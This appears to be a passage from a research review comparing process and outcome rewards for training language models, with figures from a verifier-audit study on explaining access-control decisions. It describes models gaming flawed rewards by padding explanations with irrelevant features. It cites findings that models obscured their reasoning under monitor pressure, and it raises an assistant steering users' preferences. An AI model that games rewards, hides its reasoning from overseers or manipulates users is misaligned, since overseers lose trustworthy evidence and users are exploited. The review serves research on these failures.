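The third row is the most surprising result because that version reduced wrong steps without any step labels. Its reward model was trained only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. In a separate check, such a model's predictions agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. This method would probably not work against the start-time rule, which often leads to the right answer.

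In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people label every step of a model's solutions and trained a verifier on the labels. This verifier did about 8% better than one trained on final answers, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). The verifier assessed finished solutions, so the comparison doesn't show what a model would learn if step scores were its reward.

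*Iterated Decomposition* (2023) points out that even perfect step labels can't show that the written steps produced the answer. A process reward teaches a model to write good steps, but it may not teach the model to use them.

### How much the outcomes reveal about the steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that labeling every step can provide less extra information over a single final score than it seems to. In their model, each step has a true reward, and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. The rewards of individual steps can be estimated from these sums alone, much as the price of each item can be worked out from the totals on shopping receipts if the combinations of items vary enough.

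Suppose we have n solutions of H steps each, with only their totals, and use them to estimate how well a new model would do. With high probability, the error is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of possible reward functions under consideration and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The important quantity is C, which measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new model takes any step in any situation more often than the model that produced the data.

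For example, suppose a problem has ten steps with two options at each. The old model, which produced the data, chooses at random, and the new model always takes the first option. If a situation is just the number of the current step, the new model takes the first option twice as often as the old one, so C is 2. It produces its full sequence of choices 1,024 (2^10) times as often. Earlier analyses had suggested that learning from outcomes depends on this larger number, which grows exponentially with the number of steps. The theorem uses C instead.

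For language models, most of this advantage disappears, because the situation at each token is all of the text so far. The last situation therefore contains the whole solution, and C goes back to 1,024. Jia and colleagues make this point in their analysis of DPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The theorem could still help if one treated different wordings of the same partial solution as the same situation, but someone would have to decide which wordings are equivalent.

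The assumption about sums is even more restrictive here. If any response with the right count earns 1, the true rewards include no extra credit for sorting by finish time, and no amount of data will reveal any. The theorem is about achieving good outcomes efficiently, so it can't be used to recover a preference for one procedure that the outcomes don't contain.

Jia and colleagues also analyse a popular way to get step rewards without step labels, which is to sample many completions from each point in a solution and record how often they end in the right answer. If the success rate is 40% before a step and 70% after it, the step earns 0.3. They prove that maximising these differences leads to the same best behaviour as maximising the outcome, whereas using the success rates as rewards can lead to worse behaviour. Rewarding the differences also gives the model much more precise feedback on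 which steps helped. But sorting by start time earns credit too if it raises the success rate.

### A task where a program can compute the right reasons

Process rewards also have errors, and nobody can measure these errors exactly for free-text mathematics. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where exact measurement is possible. In this task, a program allows or blocks requests, such as an AI agent's attempt to send an email, and a language model has to explain each decision in a few sentences.

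The program goes down a list of rules and applies the first one that matches. It uses ten features of the request, including the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains passwords. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can check them all. A set of features is a sufficient reason for a decision if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. It is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient.

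Suppose a program has a rule that blocks interns from sending passwords to public websites, and an intern with two previous violations tries to do so. The intern's role, the passwords and the destination are a minimal sufficient reason for blocking the request, meaning that together they are enough and none can be left out. The previous violations are irrelevant if the program would have blocked the request without them.

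The exact process reward depends on which features the explanation cites. Precision is the share of the cited features that belong to any minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers, using whichever reason it covers best. The reward is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites the three relevant features and five irrelevant ones has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it earns about 0.55.

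### Auditing the verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues made seven kinds of flawed verifier for this task. To audit a verifier, they wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often it rated the worse of two higher, counting a tie as half. They call this rate the selection error. Measuring it doesn't require a training run, and it is about 0.5 for a verifier that can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

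They then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with each verifier and recorded the exact reward throughout. The model had already learned from example explanations and started with an exact reward of 0.731. The last column gives the model's score on 96 requests under rules it hadn't seen in training. Where there were two runs, it gives both scores.

| Reward used in training | What it pays for | Selection error | Exact reward afterwards |
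|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Citing the right features and no others | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Stating the right decision | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Covering a minimal sufficient reason | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Noisy | As exact, but misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Language-model judge | As exact, but a model finds the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |
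| Out-of-date rules | As exact, but with one rule missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | As exact, but treats similar features as one | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |

The exact reward raised the average to 0.871. The outcome-only reward taught the model almost nothing, because all eight explanations in a group received the same reward in 137 of the 150 steps. The rewards were almost bound to match, since the prompt gives the decision and the model only has to repeat it. A task in which the model had to work out the decision would have provided more signal at first, but less as the model improved.

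The sufficiency reward did more harm because a sufficient set of features stays sufficient when irrelevant ones are added, so the model learned to pad its explanations with them. In one run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6 while the explanations got shorter, so a check on length would have missed the problem. In the other run, the sufficiency reward on the test requests reached 0.940 when the exact reward was only 0.667. The recall-only reward led to the same kind of padding.

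The last three rewards in the table did little harm, even though their scores were often wrong. Training compares the responses within a group, so the verifier needs to rank them correctly, but scoring them all too low by the same amount doesn't change the updates.

### How far the audit can be trusted

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula for the damage, meaning the exact reward lost compared with training on the exact reward:

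damage ≈ β × s × u

Here s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps with any signal, which can be estimated from a short trial run. β is 1.81 for verifiers that score explanations too high on average and 0.77 for those that score them too low. For the first sufficiency run, the estimated damage is 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or about 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.204.

This fit is less impressive than it looks, because they measured these selection errors and fitted the formula after the runs had finished. When they repeated the work with different software and other models, the sufficiency reward did damage in all ten runs, but the damage was only 0.017 to 0.096. Both values of β fell by more than two thirds. Verifiers that scored too high were still more harmful. The audit therefore seems useful for deciding which verifier to avoid, but not for predicting how much harm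 it would do.

The language-model judge is the study's closest equivalent to a rubric reward. Its scores were too high at the start of training, so Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the model to exploit it. The model did not, as the audit had suggested. But there was only one run, and this judge only had to find which features an explanation mentioned, which is much easier than deciding whether a proof is sound. A rubric can also fail because it leaves out something important, even if the judge applies it perfectly. Mahmoud and colleagues, whom Arunkumar and colleagues cite, treat this as a separate problem from a judge's mistakes.

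The benefits of the exact reward were also hard to detect outside the artificial rules. On 80 requests under real published access policies, the two models trained with it scored 0.740 and 0.745, compared with 0.728 for the original model. The padding model scored highest, at 0.779, because citing nearly every feature reduced its precision only slightly on those policies. All these differences were within the margin of error. Even an exact formula can reward padding on problems where citing extra features does little harm to precision.

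The study also measures whether an explanation gives the program's reasons, and not how the model arrived at the explanation.

### Reasons not to prescribe the steps

Step labels are expensive. Uesato and colleagues had labels for 1,560 solutions to school problems, or 9,856 steps, after discarding about a fifth of their data because annotators disagreed or the problems were ambiguous. Harder subjects need annotators with more expertise. An exact process reward needs no annotators, but it requires a complete formal account of what counts as a good reason. Such accounts exist for access rules and scheduling but not for most of mathematics. Uesato and colleagues give chip design as a case where outcomes are much easier to specify, because a program can measure a chip's area and power consumption, while judging each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge.

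A model can also learn to satisfy any added check without learning the intended procedure. The sufficiency reward led to padding, and Alam and Rastogi's sorting reward produced a model that sorted the activities but never chose among them. Ye and colleagues' training runs with process reward models and no reference answers also collapsed quickly.

Rewarding steps may also make cheating harder to detect. Arunkumar and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that models obscured their reasoning when training put strong pressure on it through a model that read it. Designers who reward steps that look good may therefore lose the chain of thought as evidence of shortcuts.

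Uesato and colleagues argue, though they didn't test it, that process supervision can remove some incentives to cheat, even as it creates others. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could raise its reward by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, and later changes in the users don't affect that rating, the assistant gains nothing from steering them.

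The designers may also be wrong about which procedure is best. A reward for sorting activities by finish time would penalise the equally correct method of working backwards from the latest start. The designers could easily accept that method too once someone thought of it, but in a less familiar task they might never learn that they had trained the model not to use a better method.

The same concern was one of DeepSeek's reasons for rewarding only outcomes in *DeepSeek-R1*. The developers also had practical objections to process reward models. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and manual ones don't scale. They added that a learned process reward is prone to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates training.

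The practical objections are convincing for open-ended mathematics but much weaker for scheduling, where a program can identify and check each step without a learned model. Even there, designers who only need good schedules have little reason to require one algorithm. They can reward valid schedules of the right size and train on problems where the known shortcuts fail, which leaves the model free to find any method that works. Checking the steps makes more sense when people will use them, as in Uesato and colleagues' example of teaching, where a student needs a correct explanation as well as the right answer.
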